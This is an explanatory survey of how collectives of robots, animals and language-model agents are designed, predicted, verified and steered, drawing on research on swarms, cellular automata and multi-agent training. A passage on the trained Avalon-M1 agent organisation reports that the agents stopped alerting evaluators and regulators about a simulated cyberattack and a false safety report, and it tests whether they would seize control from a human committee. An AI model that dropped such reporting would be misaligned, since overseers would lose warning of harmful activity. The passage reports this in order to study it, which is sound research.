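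Qi and Guan trace the jams to drivers choosing differently in nearly the same situation. Ten seconds into one run, three cars were going at about the same speed with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres ahead of them. Two slowed slightly and the third sped up, although its gap was the smallest. Such differences use up the space between cars until one has to brake hard, and the braking passes backwards from car to car. Wide gaps can absorb more of these differences before a car has to brake hard.

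Adding random noise to the formula-driven cars caused much smaller variations in speed, so random jitter is probably not the whole explanation. Qi and Guan did not run the most direct test, in which all the language-model drivers would have to make the same speed choice. They also used only one model, with instructions in Chinese, and set the safety program's thresholds by hand.

### What a small trial can miss

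With 2 language-model drivers among the 22, traffic flowed freely in all three runs. With 4, it flowed freely in seven runs out of ten, so a tester who ran only three trials would see no jam about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). With 5, it flowed freely in five of 11 runs and jammed in the other six, with nothing in between, so the average speed across those runs would not describe any of them. With 6, all ten runs ended in a jam.

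A larger group can also reverse the answer a smaller one gives. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words and score if they match. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. According to City St George's, the London university where Flint works, safety evaluations almost always test a single agent or a group of one fixed size.

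A larger group is not always a more severe test, however. When Qi and Guan doubled the track length and the number of cars, which kept the density the same, traffic became more stable. A trial therefore has to match the density and mix of agents as well as their number.

Measuring single agents can replace some large trials if the measurement includes whatever the agents will respond to in use. This can work even when agents have memory. Flint and colleagues recorded the model's word probabilities for every possible content of an agent's short memory, then used those records to simulate large groups, and the results agreed closely with runs of the actual model. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports that a compact fitted model, derived from the physics of magnets, predicted how groups of agents would answer new questions, including on types of network it had not been fitted to.

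Measuring the agents is difficult because there are many conditions to cover. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries for each post, because the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. The hubs, which have the most contacts, took the most queries to measure, and on an uneven network they also influence a cascade out of proportion to their number.

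## Working back from a wanted result to the agents' rules

Researchers can use measurements of single agents to predict what a group will do. A designer usually has to start from a result, such as a finished wall, and look for rules that will make a group of robots build it. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, call this an inverse problem and consider it less well understood than predicting what given rules will do.

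Many sets of rules can give the same result. For example, an ant colony can make up for lost workers through response thresholds, or through ants that carry more and hunt less when corpses pile up. Two sets of rules may give the same result in every trial and then differ once conditions change, so the designer can't choose between them from the result alone.

Small changes in a rule can also have a large effect or almost none. In the compression algorithm, particles gather only if λ, the strength of their preference for having neighbours, is high enough. A designer who raised λ slowly from 1 would still have a sprawling group at 2.1, and might give up on a rule that was nearly right.

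Working out how much each agent's behaviour contributed to a group's result is also hard. Suppose seven agents share an orchard whose apples grow only while a nearby river is clean. An agent that cleans all day eats nothing, so its own score is zero even though its work helps the apples grow. The team's total score does not show which agents did the cleaning.

Designers deal with these difficulties by deriving the rules, by searching for them with artificial evolution, or by training the agents.

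### Compiling a building into traffic rules

Werfel and colleagues' robots build with square bricks, as termites build with soil. A user describes the building, and a program called a compiler turns the description into a map that every robot carries. For each site, the map gives the final height of the brick stack and the directions in which robots may travel to neighbouring sites. It does not specify which robot should place which brick, or when.

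Choosing the directions is the hard part. A robot can climb or descend only one brick at a time, so every site must lie on a route from the first brick to an exit without any taller step. Robots also cannot force a brick into a gap between two others, so each row has to grow outwards from one brick. A building may have many valid maps or none. The compiler adds arrows row by row, backtracking whenever they form a loop or cut off a site, until it finds a valid map or establishes that none exists.

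The robots' own program is the same for every building. A robot fetches a brick, climbs on at the first brick and follows the arrows. It may add its brick to the site where it stands if three conditions hold:

- The stack there is below its final height.
- Every neighbouring site with an arrow leading to it is higher or already finished.
- Every neighbouring site that its own arrows lead to is equally high, or has a final height that differs by more than one brick, so that no robot will ever step across.

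The robot then steps forward and places the brick behind it, on the site it has just left.

Suppose the plan is a row of three stacks that are 1, 2 and 1 bricks high, and the first stack is already built. One robot adds a brick to the middle site. The next robot cannot add a second brick there, because the third site is still bare and the drop to it would be two bricks. It walks on and fills the third site instead, and another robot can then finish the middle. Each robot checks only neighbouring sites, but it can infer from them what stands further away, because all the robots obey the same rule.

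Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following this rule will complete the building. The robots never create a step that blocks their route, make a required site impossible to fill, place conflicting bricks, or reach a point where the rule forbids every remaining brick. The designer therefore specifies the finished building but leaves the order of work largely open.

The proof concerns the rule and assumes that robots keep track of where they are and place bricks correctly. The physical test used three robots. National Geographic's *Inspired by Swarming Termites, Robots Can Build Without Supervision* reports that in one demonstration they built four stairs, the tallest four blocks high.

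### A thousand robots and one picture

Later in 2014, Michael Rubenstein and others in Radhika Nagpal's group at Harvard had 1,024 robots arrange themselves into a chosen shape. Only a few robot swarms had exceeded 100 members by then, according to the Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm*. The robots, called Kilobots, slide on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages over about three body widths. They can estimate a neighbour's distance but not its direction.

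Every robot has the same program and a picture of the shape. The user places four seed robots to mark where the shape should form, next to a tightly packed group of the others. Robots on the outside of the group set off a few at a time and follow its edge until they reach the seeds. Each works out its coordinates from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already have theirs. Once inside the shape, a robot keeps following the edge of the robots already there. It stops when it is about to leave the shape, or when it comes close to a stationary robot that is the same number of steps from the seeds, so the shape fills up in layers.

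Rubenstein's group proved that the method works for shapes in one piece with no holes, subject to some further restrictions. The proof guarantees the overall shape but not the position of any particular robot. The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours, and 11 trials with smaller groups also succeeded without human help. The shapes were slightly warped because robots pass on small errors in their coordinates.

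Rare faults would have stopped the algorithm if the robots had run it exactly as first derived. Suppose a robot's motor sticks once in every 1,000 hours of running. The fault would usually not appear in a 12-hour trial with 10 robots, but it would occur about 12 times in a trial with 1,024. A stuck robot blocks every robot following the edge behind it, and a robot knocked out of place gives its neighbours false coordinates.

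The robots cannot sense either fault in themselves, but both faults change the distances between neighbours in recognisable ways, so the group added rules for neighbours to monitor one another. A stuck robot can restart its motors or signal the others to go round it, and a displaced one can recalculate its position. Nagpal says in *Autonomous robots* (2014) that testing on real robots helped her group learn to recognise and prevent failures that occur at this scale.

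### Robots that half fail

The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* reports that if one of the termite-inspired robots breaks or leaves, the others are unaffected. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini observe that authors claim this kind of robustness more often than they support it with analysis.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the claim by deliberately causing failures in a swarm and modelling its reliability. With the worst kind of partial failure, reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew. For example, in a swarm heading for a beacon, a robot with broken motors may keep sensing and signalling. Its neighbours treat it as working and stay near it, so it can hold the whole swarm in place.

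This problem can get worse as the swarm grows. Suppose each robot has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in this way during a mission, and one such failure is enough to hold the swarm back. The chance that none of N robots fails this way is 0.99ᴺ, which is 90 per cent for 10 robots, 37 per cent for 100 and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. If the failed robots went completely dead instead, and the mission needed only 80 per cent of the swarm, swarms of all three sizes would almost always succeed.

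There is therefore evidence that swarms tolerate robots that drop out, but not that they tolerate robots that partly fail and keep influencing others. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, draws the same distinction and notes that adding robots does not solve the problem of partial failure. The swarm has to detect faulty members and deal with them, as the Kilobots do. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) also concludes that swarms need active fault tolerance. Even a robot that has stopped working completely can do harm if it is in the way. For example, a builder that stopped on a staircase one brick wide would presumably block every robot behind it.

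### Evolving the rules

A designer using artificial evolution needs to know how to score the group's result, but not how the group should do its work. Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, used this method to see whether robots would divide a task as some leafcutter ants do. Some of these ants cut leaves in a tree and drop the pieces, while others collect them from the ground.

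In the simulation, teams of four robots had to bring items from the top of a slope to a nest beyond the bottom. Robots climbed at a tenth of their normal speed, but an item dropped on the slope slid down and joined a pile. The researchers gave the robots three ways of moving: towards a distant light, away from it or at random. The robots could also pick up and drop items, sense which part of the arena they were in, and remember simple internal states. A rule combined these elements. For example, a rule could make a robot on the slope drop its item with a certain probability.

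Each evolutionary run tested 100 sets of rules per generation, with all four robots in a team following the same set. The score was the number of items the team brought to the nest in 5,000 simulated seconds. The program mutated and recombined sets to produce the next generation, and sets with higher scores were more likely to be used. Each set had three trials, so a run of 2,000 generations required 600,000 trials, or about 95 years of simulated foraging. The researchers completed 22 runs in three months on a computer cluster.

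In 13 of the runs, the final robots moved most items in stages, with one robot dropping an item and another collecting it. On flat ground, no run produced this division of labour. The best evolved team brought in 135 items on average. The best team with hand-written roles (two droppers and two collectors) brought in 144, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evolved robots switched between tasks. In one of the best teams, all four started at the top and some moved down as the pile grew. If a robot on its way back up came across an item in the pile, it took it. Otherwise, it continued to the top. The pile thus regulated the number of collectors through stigmergy. The robots' memory could in principle have supported response thresholds, but none evolved. Unlike in Duarte and colleagues' simulated colonies, switching tasks took time because it meant a slow climb.

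The eight best sets each contained 4 to 11 rules, so quite different programs solved the same problem. Other runs got stuck on poor solutions, including two in which robots kept picking items up and dropping them all over the arena. When the researchers tested the eight best sets on teams of 20 robots in an arena five times as large, the teams collected on average 4.4 times as many items as before.

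Ferrante and colleagues evolved and tested these rules only in simulation, though they note that programs developed in the same simulator have moved to real robots with little or no change. Evolution selects whatever works in the simulated world, where items slid to the pile at 1 metre per second. On a real slope some might stick or roll away, and the strategy could lose part of its advantage. The designer controls the available actions, the score and the simulated world, but has to study the winning rules to learn how they work. That is feasible with 11 rules, but not with the millions of numerical weights in a neural network.

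### Cleaners and eaters

Training adjusts those weights by trial and error. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained groups of seven small language-model agents to play a game like the orchard example. Apples grew only while the river was clean enough, and the team's score was the number of apples eaten in 150 steps. All seven agents shared a base model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of additional weights that training could change.

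In each round, the team played four games. The training method gave every agent the same credit for a game:

A = (R − μ)/σ

Here R is the team's score in that game, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four scores. If the scores were 60, 80, 100 and 120, each agent's credit for the best game would be about 1.34. Training would then make each agent more likely to repeat what it did in that game, even if it stood still throughout. Over many rounds, useful behaviour should coincide with high scores more often than useless behaviour does.

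The untrained model scored zero. In the main comparison, the trained team averaged 93 apples per game. Three agents became eaters, three became cleaners that ate nothing, and one hardly moved, though nobody had assigned these roles. When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged only 0.10 apples. It had occasionally reached about 55 during training but could not sustain both roles, because learning to clean and learning to eat changed the same weights.

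The designer's influence was larger than this suggests. When agents controlled their individual movements, they fired the cleaning beam almost every time, usually to no effect, and training strengthened the habit. Every game scored zero, so the credit formula had no score differences to use. Mao and Perrault then gave agents a menu of larger actions, such as "clean the dirt at this position", and a conventional program worked out the steps. When agents wrote out such actions freely instead of choosing from the menu, the team averaged 60 apples and all seven agents ate, so private adapters alone were not enough to produce the roles. The role split is also less certain than the score, because Mao and Perrault checked it in only one training run.

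A team can also score highly while one agent is mostly idle. In a cooking game where either of two agents could make soup alone, one did most of the work while the other chose to wait 72 per cent of the time. The agents cooperated only when the layout forced them to pass ingredients across a counter. In that layout, the trained pair delivered an average of 7.6 soups, and neither agent could deliver any alone.

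### One rule for any number of agents

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single rule for every member of a group. Each agent sees its own data, messages from a few neighbours, its current commitment and its remaining budget. It does not know the group's size and has no assigned role. A language model chooses the agent's action, message and any change of commitment together.

The researchers trained the model to imitate a teacher, GPT-4o, which saw one agent's view at a time and chose a response. This avoided having to assign credit for the group's result. They also trained the model to make the same decision when its neighbours' labels were shuffled, and to predict how the messages around it would change next.

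In one benchmark, each agent held part of the information needed for an answer. The table compares Waggle's success rate with that of a hand-written local rule.

| Number of agents | Hand-written rule | Waggle |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.6% | 86.3% |
| 32 | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| 64 | 15.0% | 58.2% |

The hand-written rule looked nearly as good as Waggle in small groups but failed in the largest one. Waggle's success rate fell more slowly as groups grew. With 128 agents and no further training, it was 83 per cent of the rate with 64 agents. Waggle still solved only 17 per cent of the hardest tasks with 64 agents.

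Much of the coordination depended on a fixed program that Zou and colleagues wrote by hand. The program controls how messages travel and how long they last, while training determines which response the agents choose. It makes messages expire, as pheromone does, prevents agents from making a claim look stronger merely by passing it on, and lets them abandon a commitment. When late evidence contradicted the group's answer, groups trained with the two additional exercises recovered in 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for groups trained only to imitate. Recovery collapsed if the researchers removed either the handling of conflicting evidence or the ability to withdraw a commitment. Without expiry, most groups still recovered, but more slowly.

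### An organisation trained on one reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained language-model agents to work as a small company. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. They all use the same 120-billion-parameter model, but the chief executive gives each specialist a different role description.

Training lasted 200 steps and drew on 147 environments, including software projects and simulated businesses. The researchers added up the rewards earned by all the agents in an attempt, compared the total with other attempts at the same task, and applied the result to everything every agent had written, without estimating individual contributions. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, gave the agents a reason to work in parallel, and the researchers penalised organisations that hired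 too few agents.

This crude form of credit was enough to raise the average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent during training. On a benchmark of difficult mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8 per cent as a single agent and 39.0 per cent with eight hires. But a single agent required to write as much text as the whole organisation scored 38.8 per cent, so the gain came mostly from more computation. The organisation was faster, taking about 48 minutes per problem instead of 132. On some programming tests, the eight-hire organisation did worse than one agent.

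Agents with the same rule can specialise if their situations differ and the rule responds to the difference. Avalon-M1's agents shared all their weights but could take different roles because they had different instructions and histories. Ferrante and colleagues' identical robots behaved differently depending on where they were and what they found. Training does not always find a rule that responds to such differences, as Mao and Perrault's shared adapter shows.

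### Structure and habits nobody requested

Avalon-M1's design includes a chief executive but does not require middle managers. In software-building environments, "lead" roles still rose from about 1 to 11 per cent of hires during training. Specialists read the lead engineer's work log 15 times as often as another colleague's. The lead was mainly a builder, making twice as many production tool calls as the other specialists. Agents also began to check one another's work more often, and the share of organisations with at least one peer review rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

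A hierarchy reduces the number of working relationships. Nine agents who all deal with one another have 36 relationships to maintain, while a reporting tree connects them with eight. Zarov and colleagues found that the time spent on coordination grew with team size roughly as it would in a tree.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, looked for hierarchy among three simulated agents that had learned to push a box past obstacles. They measured how strongly each agent's action responds to small changes in another agent's state. An agent's rank is the others' total response to it minus its total response to them. If two agents respond to a third with strengths 0.6 and 0.4, and it responds to each with strength 0.1, its rank is 0.8.

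By this definition, any difference between scores counts as a hierarchy, and three trained agents will almost never score exactly the same. The leading agent could also change as the task moved from straight pushing to avoiding obstacles or turning the box, which is more informative. Repeating the training from different initial weights sometimes produced one persistent leader and sometimes leaders that alternated. A designer who fixes only the task and the reward may therefore get a different chain of influence from each training run.

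Training also changed how Avalon-M1's agents dealt with people outside the organisation. In a test where they could take control from a human committee, none ever did. After 50 training steps, every run included at least one report to an independent inspector. From step 100 onwards, at most 7 per cent of runs included either such a report or a petition to the committee. In a simulated cyberattack, agents kept refusing to take part, but the share of runs in which any agent alerted the evaluators fell from 77 per cent to zero. In a third test, at least 99 per cent of the agents refused to sign a false safety report. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68 to about 37 per cent, then partly recovered, and by the end the net change was not significant.

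Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because agents earned no reward for it, though their experiments cannot isolate the cause. They plan to reward reporting in later training, which would test that explanation.

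## What can be predicted or proved about a collective in advance

Designers usually find out what a set of rules does by running it. Each run covers only one starting point and a limited time, so calculating or proving the result beforehand would be better. The limits of calculation and proof are clearest in cellular automata, which are among the simplest collectives.

### A row of cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. All the cells update at once by the same rule, which determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each is black or white, and its only neighbours are the cells on either side. A cell and its two neighbours can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule needs an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them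 from 0 to 255.

Under Rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. A stretch of black cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, so anyone can predict, without running the automaton, that a stretch of 1,000 cells will disappear after 500 steps.

Rule 110 is hardly more complicated. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay the same. Writing 1 for black, a single black cell grows into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Longer rows develop a regular background with small patterns, or "particles", that move across it and change when they collide. Matthew Cook proved that, given a suitable starting row, these collisions can run any program that a computer can run, with some particles acting as data and others as instructions.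 Mathematicians call such an automaton *universal*.

### Questions with no general method of answer

Universality limits prediction because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no program can tell for every program whether it eventually stops. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that applies H to D itself and does the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "never stops". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. A question is *undecidable* if no method answers it correctly in every case.

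A universal automaton can run any program, so some questions about its future are undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* gives the example of whether a starting row will ever die out, which is equivalent to asking whether a program stops.

In 1994 the Finnish mathematician Jarkko Kari proved a similar result about rules instead of starting rows. An automaton's *limit set* consists of the rows that can still occur no matter how many steps have passed, so it describes long-run behaviour. Kari showed that no method can decide for every rule whether its limit set has a given property, unless all limit sets have that property or none do. This is a bigger problem for designers than Turing's result, because they choose the rule.

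These proofs need a row of unlimited length. A closed ring of n black and white cells has only 2ⁿ arrangements, so within 2ⁿ steps it must repeat one and then follow the same cycle forever. Running it until the first repeat answers any question about its future. This takes at most about a million steps for 20 cells, but for 100 cells it could take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Many questions can be answered faster, but the worst cases are among the hardest problems that a computer with limited memory can solve.

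### Weak emergence and irreducibility

In Fromm's summary, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a state of the whole *weakly emergent* if it follows from the states and rules of the parts but can be derived only by simulation. This definition is narrower than the usual sense of "emergent". For example, the tipping point at which agents begin to follow a majority can be found with a short calculation, so it would not count as weakly emergent.

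Wolfram calls an automaton *computationally irreducible* if finding its state after a million steps requires running it for a million steps or doing a computation of equal length. Rule 128 is reducible, because a subtraction gives the width of a black stretch at any later time. Wolfram argued from numerical experiments that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, and that irreducible systems are common in nature. Israeli and Goldenfeld consider the definition somewhat loose, since running times are hard to compare across different kinds of computer. Of the 256 simplest rules, they knew of a proof of irreducibility only for Rule 110.

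### Whether unpredictable means uncontrollable

Fromm writes that systems with emergent properties are "unpredictable and therefore hard to control", but adds that a system is much more controllable if its engineers can roughly anticipate what kinds of event will occur. The theorems do not imply that an unpredictable system is hard to control.

Undecidability means that no single method works for every case, but a particular case can still be easy to decide. Designers can choose rules they know how to prove things about, as Werfel and colleagues did with their construction robots.

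The theorems also concern exact states, and an operator may need only a coarse fact, such as whether a road is jammed. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarse descriptions of all 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail in each block, and searched for another automaton that reproduced what was left. They required an exact match:

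C(fᵀᵗ(a)) = gᵗ(C(a))

Here a is the starting row, C discards detail, f is one step of the original automaton, and g is one step of the coarse one. Running the original for T × t steps and then discarding detail must give the same result as discarding it first and running the coarse automaton for t steps. They found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Working through the possibilities shows that three adjacent cells can all be black only if those three and the cell on either side were all black one step earlier. Three steps earlier, nine cells in a row must have been black. Suppose the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all its cells are black. Every three steps,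 a block is then black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black before, which is Rule 128. An operator who cared only about solid black regions could predict when each would disappear and know that no new ones would form, without simulating the rest.

This does not work for every coarse fact. Nobody had proved that Rule 146 is irreducible, and the predictable description that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for Rule 110 is trivial, because it tracks only the sequence 01010, which can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. They found a more useful description of a universal automaton with 14 states per cell. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure, though they had filled in unused parts of the automaton's rule in a convenient way. They found no coarse description for sixteen of the simplest rules, including Rule 30, perhaps only because they lacked computing power. Some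 irreducible systems are therefore predictable at a coarse level, but the fact that an operator needs may not be predictable.

Control also does not always require a forecast. The path of each air molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions (*Prediction*, 2010), but a thermostat keeps the office at 20 °C without forecasting even the temperature. It needs a thermometer and a heater that is known to raise the temperature and has enough power to warm the room faster than it cools. Conversely, astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot prevent it.

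An operator who can measure the right quantity and push it in the right direction may therefore control an irreducible collective. But feedback corrects an error only after it has appeared. If a single error would be disastrous, or if the group could get stuck in a state that nobody can reverse, the operator needs some assurance beforehand.

### Calculating the average

Rate equations predict how many agents, on average, will be in each state, such as searching or waiting. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, shows how to write them from the agents' own program. The modeller lists the possible states and estimates how often agents switch between them. The average number of agents in a state then changes at the rate agents enter it minus the rate they leave it. The equation for bees committed to a nest site is a rate equation.

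One of their examples is an experiment by Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues, in which two to six robots had to pull four sticks out of holes. One robot could lift a stick only halfway, so it held on and waited for a second robot to finish the job. The experimenters then put the stick back. Lerman and colleagues simplified the robots' program so that a waiting robot gives up at random, at a constant rate γ. If n is the share of robots that are searching and β is the number of robots per stick, then

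dn/dt = −n[1 − β(1 − n)] + 0.35βn(1 − n) + γ(1 − n)

The first term covers searching robots that find a free stick and start waiting. The second covers waiting robots that get help, and the third covers those that give up. The factor is 0.35 because a robot is 35 per cent as likely to grip a stick held by another robot as it is to grip a free one. The unit of time is the average time a robot takes to find a stick when all the sticks are free.

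Each success needs one searching robot and one waiting robot, so successes are most frequent when half the robots are doing each. Setting n to ½ and dn/dt to zero gives the best rate of giving up:

γ = 1 − 0.675β

With two robots and four sticks, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.66, which means an average wait of a little under 20 seconds in the experimenters' arena. The formula gives a negative γ above about 1.5 robots per stick, so robots should never give up. The experiments had also shown a best waiting time when robots were scarce and no benefit from giving up when they were plentiful. Solving the equation takes no longer for 5,000 robots than for five.

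However, an average can hide a chance event that stops the whole group. For four robots that never give up and four sticks, the equation settles at n = 0.26, with about one robot always searching. But that robot will eventually find the one free stick, and all four robots will then wait forever. In a large group, it could take an extremely long time for every robot to be waiting at once. Lerman and colleagues cite a model of task allocation in ants in which the averages were already accurate with ten ants.

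The method also assumes that an agent's next action depends only on its present state. A modeller can include memory in the state, but the number of states then grows quickly, which is a serious problem for language-model agents with long records of past work. The method further assumes that agents mix fairly evenly. In a model of robots collecting pucks, Lerman and colleagues had to double the encounter rate for robots heading home, because robots crowded together there. Near a tipping point, the average may not match any actual run, as with the simulated traffic that either flowed freely or jammed.

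### Checking a few robots to settle every larger swarm

Unlike an average, *model checking* can give a guarantee about a particular run. A program works through every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for a violation of some requirement. The number of states can make this impractical. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) checked one swarm program in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*. It had 423 states with one robot and 177,243 with three, and the check ran out of time with seven. Even a successful check of seven robots would not by itself show whether eight would meet the requirement.

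The two computer scientists therefore look for a *cut-off*, a number of agents beyond which adding more cannot change the answer. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gives an easy case. Each robot moves along its own track and should stop at position 2, 3 or 4, but its position sensor may be wrong by one. It stops when the sensor reads 3 or more. At position 1 the reading is at most 2, so the robot does not stop too early, and at position 4 the reading is at least 3, so it never overshoots.

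This requirement concerns one robot at a time, so checking one robot is enough to prove it for any number of robots. A requirement about what one robot knows of another's position requires checking two robots, which took the program under 0.1 seconds. With 90 robots, an ordinary check had not finished building its model after an hour. The proof works because any additional robot can imitate one already in the model and so introduces no new behaviour, but these robots hardly affect one another.

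In the "alpha algorithm", a robot moves straight ahead while it has enough neighbours within radio range. If it loses them, it turns round, and when it regains contact it makes a random quarter turn. In 2015, Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked whether every robot would always regain contact on a five-by-five grid with opposite edges joined. This held for two robots but not for three. If two set off east and one west, the lone robot loses contact, turns round and travels east at the same speed as the others, so it never catches up.

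After about nine minutes, the program established that three was a cut-off, so the requirement also fails in every larger swarm. The requirement fails if at least one possible run violates it, and in a swarm of 100 such a run might be very unlikely. Model checking finds such a run but does not show how often it would happen. A rate equation describes typical behaviour and can miss rare failures.

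A cut-off may not exist, and the search for one may never end. The general problem of verifying swarms of every size is undecidable for the same reason as Turing's halting problem. Suppose a swarm of n robots together carries out the first n steps of a program and raises an alarm if the program stops. A swarm of any given size can be checked, but proving that no swarm of any size will raise the alarm would also prove that the program never stops.

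A related method checks whether a property appears once a swarm is large enough and then holds at every larger size. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio present a procedure that always answers this question for the swarms it covers. They applied it to the "beta algorithm", which is meant to gather robots into a cluster, again on a five-by-five grid. The procedure showed that the answer for a swarm of 16 also holds for all larger swarms. That answer was negative, so no swarm of 16 or more is certain to form a permanent cluster that every member knows about.

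The procedure can always finish because adding robots beyond some number produces no new situations. This is because the arena is finite and each robot responds to which actions its neighbours take, not directly to how many of them take each one. The procedure's use is limited because a rule that depends on a quorum is hard to express in this form, and because the model lets any number of robots share one square, which real robots cannot do.

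Small changes in the assumptions can determine whether a general method exists. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, studied robots on a ring of unknown size. Whether the robots can ever reach a forbidden state is decidable if they all move in step, but undecidable in general if each moves in its own time. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, show that checking swarms of every size is also undecidable in general when the agents behave randomly. They offer a procedure that settles only some cases.

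Cut-off methods can also measure how much failure a swarm tolerates. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes how Kouvaros and Lomuscio added faulty robots to a model of the alpha algorithm and calculated the ratio of faulty to working robots at which the swarm stops meeting its requirements. The method addresses the partial failures that make real swarms less robust than they seem, as long as the designer models the right faults.

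Designers can also build agents to fit a method of analysis. Lerman and colleagues suggest making agents closely match the assumptions of the equations, so that the predictions hold. Such agents may perform worse than more elaborate ones, so the designer has to decide how much performance to give up for predictability.

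## Changing a collective through a few of its members

An operator who cannot rewrite the agents' rules may still be able to add a few agents or take over some existing ones. The other agents keep following their own rules, but those rules make them respond to their neighbours, some of which now act for the operator. When the response creates positive feedback, as in a flock whose members copy one another's heading, every agent that changes helps to change others. Negative feedback works against the operator. In the threshold model of an ant colony, if an outsider feeds some of the larvae, the workers do that much less feeding.

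### Leaders that nobody recognises

Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated groups in which only a few members knew where to go. The agents follow the same three rules as Reynolds's boids, with separation taking priority. These rules give each agent a social direction d, an arrow of length 1. Uninformed agents simply follow d, while informed agents also have a preferred direction g, and follow the combined arrow

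d + ωg

The weight ω sets how much the preference counts. If an agent's neighbours lead it east but it prefers north, it aims 27 degrees north of east when ω is 0.5, 45 degrees when ω is 1 and 63 degrees when ω is 2.

If there are enough informed agents, they can guide the group without signalling and without the others knowing who is informed. According to Princeton University's *Flocking together* (2005), informed agents had to make up about half of a group of 10 (about five agents) to guide it accurately, but less than 5 per cent of a group of 200 (fewer than ten). This is probably because uninformed agents have no preferred direction, so nothing in the group consistently opposes a small bias, and alignment passes it on.

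Having informed agents push harder is a poor substitute for having more of them. With one informed agent in a group of 50, the strength of the push (ω) made little difference. With five, a higher ω made the group more accurate but also more likely to split, because the informed agents could leave the rest behind.

Couzin and colleagues also gave two sets of informed agents different destinations. With five on each side in a group of 100, the group took the average direction if the two directions were similar, and picked one at random if they were far apart. When the directions differed widely, adding one agent to one side was enough for the group to choose that side, so an operator with five agents would tend to lose to a rival with six.

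A natural example is a honeybee swarm flying to a site that its scouts have chosen by quorum. Couzin and colleagues point out that only about 5 per cent of the bees know the way.

### Robots among cockroaches

The uninformed agents in Couzin's simulations had no preference about where they went, but cockroaches prefer to rest in the dark. They also stay longer where others are resting, so a group usually gathers under one shelter. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) used the cockroaches' tendency to stay near others to counteract their preference for the dark.

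In their model, a cockroach leaves a shelter at the rate

Q = θ / (1 + ρ[(x + βr)/S]ⁿ)

Here x is the number of cockroaches in the shelter, r is the number of robots in it, and S is the number of cockroaches the shelter can hold. The rate of leaving an empty shelter, θ, depends on how dark the shelter is, and ρ and n determine how strongly other occupants prolong a stay. If n is 2 and this influence is strong, doubling the number of occupants makes each stay about four times as long. β is the weight of one robot relative to one cockroach.

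Cockroaches recognise one another mainly by a blend of chemicals on their bodies, so a bare robot has little influence on them. The researchers extracted this blend from adult males and put it on filter paper wrapped round each robot, at the same concentration as on a live insect. The robots looked nothing like cockroaches, but the insects accepted them. Each robot also followed the same resting rule as a cockroach, except that the researchers had swapped its responses to light and dark.

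In each three-hour trial, 16 individuals could choose between two shelters, one darker than the other. Groups of 16 cockroaches settled on one shelter in 22 of 30 trials, and chose the lighter one in 27 per cent of those 22. When four robots replaced four of the cockroaches, the groups that settled chose the lighter shelter 61 per cent of the time. In the other 39 per cent, the cockroaches drew the robots into the darker shelter, even though the robots were programmed to prefer the lighter one.

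The robots therefore changed the odds but did not determine the result, even though they made up a quarter of the group. Others could draw them away from the lighter shelter because their rule also made them respond to the presence of others. A robot programmed never to leave that shelter might have ended up resting there alone.

### One agent with a complete view

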